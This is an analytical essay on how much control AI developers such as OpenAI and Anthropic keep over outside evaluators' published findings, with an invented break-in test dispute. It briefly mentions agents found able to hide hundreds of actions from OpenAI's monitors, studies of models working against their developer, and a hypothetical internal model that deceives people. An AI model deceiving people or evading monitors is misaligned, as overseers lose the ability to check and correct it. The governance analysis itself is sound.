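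Suppose the reviewer of the invented break-in test finds 14 successes that the program wrongly rejected, which raises the score to 52% and puts the model over its 50% threshold. If she can reach her own conclusion but not publish it, she can tell only the developer. If she can publish the conclusion but not the evidence, the public learns that she disagrees with the developer but has to take her word for it. If she can also publish the 14 transcripts, any programmer could check her work. If the developer removes the transcripts, she can still tell readers that they exist, provided her contract allows it.

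METR had only partial control over publication when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It reached its own conclusion that further development on the existing trend posed little risk for six months, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post before METR could publish it. METR's argument also relied on an upper limit of 20 hours for the time horizon of future models. In its table of OpenAI's assurances, METR wrote beside this limit that OpenAI "shared confidential information related to our assumptions", so readers knew there was evidence but couldn't examine it.

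To its credit, METR disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve it. A legal team may need to check for trade secrets, but a communications team mainly protects the company's reputation, so its approval is harder to justify. METR's finding was favourable, so this case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done with an unfavourable one.

### The negotiations over editorial control

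The contract excerpts that OpenAI published the same month required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their research. Evaluators also had to keep confidential the output of unreleased models, their own work product and the terms of the contract. "Unreleased" covered saved versions of a model, so an evaluator who had seen an earlier version behave worse would have needed permission to say so even after the launch.

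OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer that must approve publication can still distort the public record without editing any report. Suppose evaluators write 100 reviews, 20 of them unfavourable, and developers block 16 of those 20. The public then sees 84 reviews, and only four of them (about 5%) are unfavourable.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. Two unnamed people familiar with the talks said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as of 5 October. By 8 October, according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some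 evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, so it may have described some of them. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve their reports while they learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

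A new evaluator might well misunderstand a model or accidentally reveal a secret. Anthropic could correct the misunderstanding by commenting on a draft and protect the secret by redacting it. The right to approve reports mainly adds the power to block reports that are accurate and contain no secrets. New evaluators are also the least able to resist that power, because they have no record with the company and want to be invited back.

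OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This practice is an improvement on the 2025 excerpts, but its value depends on how much OpenAI treats as confidential. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

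OpenAI had made at least one exception to that practice over the summer. METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system and wrote a 61-page report for the company, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary and that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers therefore can't tell whether such a summary is complete or heavily cut. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

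### The terms by November

| Arrangement | Publishing the conclusion | Publishing the evidence | Saying what is missing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Not independently | The Straits Times |
| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Anthropic must approve the report | The same approval applies | The same approval applies | Reuters |
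| Apollo at OpenAI | Two reports | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, including refusals to confirm what employees said | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Released models only | OpenAI may request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | Transluce |

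Apollo's terms with OpenAI protect its conclusions better than its evidence. Apollo will publish one report on whether training encouraged models to work against their developer, and another on evaluations, internal use and whether monitors could detect such behaviour. OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the removal affects readers' ability to judge that conclusion.

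Transluce has editorial control of its report, but the grounds for redaction are broad, since almost everything an embedded evaluator looks at over six weeks is non-public. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would allow redaction only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, and would set a time limit on the process. Transluce's announcement mentions no time limit, so a slow review could delay the report even if nothing is redacted.

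The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the more serious restriction, because the first assessments are meant to include internal use. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use. If that model deceives people, Transluce can tell OpenAI but not the public. If a developer shelved a model because of what a reviewer found, that finding could not be published either. For example, a reviewer who had tested GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms could not have published her results, because OpenAI did not release the model.

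A reviewer with full editorial control can still be influenced by how the developer might react. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

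### What employees say

Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it has independent proof or an attestation, a formal statement by OpenAI that the information is true. According to NPR, OpenAI has a process for attesting to things that assessors learn informally.

There is a good case for attestation. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR an answer about training pressure that turned out to be doubtful, apparently because of internal miscommunication. A company will probably check a statement more carefully if it has to sign it. A formal statement is also easier to hold against the company later than an engineer's informal remark.

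OpenAI can refuse to attest to the statements that hurt it. Apollo can then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. If Apollo can't repeat the statement, readers will know there is a gap but not whether it concerns a trivial detail or a serious fault. They may also hold every refusal against OpenAI, even when it refused because the employee was wrong. A short reason for each refusal, such as "the employee was mistaken" or "this would reveal a training method", would help both sides.

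### Where a dispute goes

If Transluce wants to print a passage from a model's chain of thought and OpenAI asks it to remove the passage, the disagreement goes first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, under the terms Transluce has published. Transluce can also go directly to the committee if that route is insufficient, which is useful because the executives may be the people who want the passage removed.

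The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so its members can compare the passage management wants to cut with the reason given for cutting it. They could press management to withdraw the request. If the passage suggested that a model was dangerous, they could also ask for more tests, have somebody re-score the transcripts or hold back a release.

But the published terms don't require the committee to do any of this. Transluce has no stated right to a decision by a particular date or to an explanation, and its announcement doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a redaction. The public can't demand the unredacted report, and the committee has no published duty to release it or to disclose that there was a dispute. If Transluce loses a dispute, its main remedy is to tell readers that the restrictions affected its conclusions.

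This route covers access, redactions and other conditions of the work, but not disagreements about whether a model is dangerous. That omission protects Transluce, because it doesn't need OpenAI's agreement on its conclusions, but also leaves nobody responsible for finding out which side is right. The directors will have two conflicting accounts and must choose between them or ask for more evidence.

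When a listed company in the United States changes its financial auditor, it must disclose any significant accounting disagreements with the old auditor over roughly the previous two years. The old auditor then writes a letter saying whether it accepts the company's account, and the company must file that letter publicly. An AI developer that replaces a critical evaluator has no similar duty.

### An invented dispute

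In the break-in test, the developer reports a score of 45%, or 90 of 200 attempts. Because the threshold is about ability, the reviewer also counts the 12 failed attempts in which the chain of thought shows the model had found a way in but decided not to use it. That raises the score to 51%, so in her view the model has crossed the threshold.

The developer disagrees, with some justification. Under its written rule, an attempt succeeds only if the model recovers the secret string, and a plan that looks good may fail in practice. But an engineer then tells the reviewer that colleagues have tried three of the 12 plans by hand and that all three worked, though the reviewer can find no record of these tests.

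Suppose she works under Transluce's publication terms, combined with Apollo's rule about employees.

| Information | Board committee | Public, if customers can use the model | Public, if only staff can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's 51% and her conclusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| The developer's 45% and its reply | Yes, from management | If the developer publishes them | If the developer publishes them |
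| The 12 chains of thought | Yes | Only the parts that survive redaction | No |
| The engineer's account | If the reviewer includes it | Only if the developer attests to it or she finds other proof | No |
| The fact that evidence is missing | It has the full report | Yes, if this affected her conclusion | Only that she can't publish results on such models |

The committee is well placed to settle the matter. It can ask management whether anyone tried the three plans, and it can have somebody try all 12, which would probably take a few days. If at least ten work, the model has at least 100 successes out of 200, or 50%, and has crossed the threshold. If nine or fewer work, the developer was right about the result, but the model is so close to the threshold that directors might want the safeguards anyway.

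If the committee doesn't ask, the outcome depends on who uses the model. If it is on sale, journalists and other researchers would know that the reviewer and the developer disagree, and could ask why nobody had tried the 12 plans. If only the company's staff use it, the public might see only the developer's 45%, or nothing at all. Staff could keep running it on the company's own computers, where a model that can break into networks might do a great deal of harm.

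### Public reports and confidential ones

The best argument for reporting confidentially to a board is that the reviewer can be specific. METR and Redwood found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. Describing the method publicly could have helped someone exploit it, and the two groups had not verified OpenAI's repairs. A confidential report can also quote a chain of thought in full or describe a secret training method. Directors can act on the report before a launch, which the public usually cannot do.

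Publication matters most when the board does nothing. Directors may trust management too much or value a successful launch, and if the report is confidential, nobody outside will know that they ignored a warning. The public also bears much of the risk from a wrong decision. Publication also lets outside experts correct reviewers' mistakes. ITPro quotes OpenAI's own argument that public reporting by independent assessors gives people "a clearer view" of how companies manage risk.

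A developer can report to both its board and the public, because they need different amounts of detail. A board committee should get the full report as soon as the reviewer finishes it. The public should get the reviewer's conclusion at the same time, but the evidence can wait if there is a good reason. Security researchers often handle software flaws this way. They tell the company privately, commonly give it about 90 days to fix the flaw, and then publish the details. Some evidence, such as instructions for a biological weapon, should stay confidential permanently.

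The contract should also guarantee a short public statement that the developer can't edit or delay. In the invented dispute, the reviewer could write that she believes the model crossed the company's threshold for network attacks, that the company disagrees, and that the strongest evidence is confidential. This would not reveal training methods or help anyone break into a system. OpenAI made a similar disclosure in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the still unreleased GPT-6 Astra, so there is a precedent even if a developer objects to revealing what an unreleased model can do.
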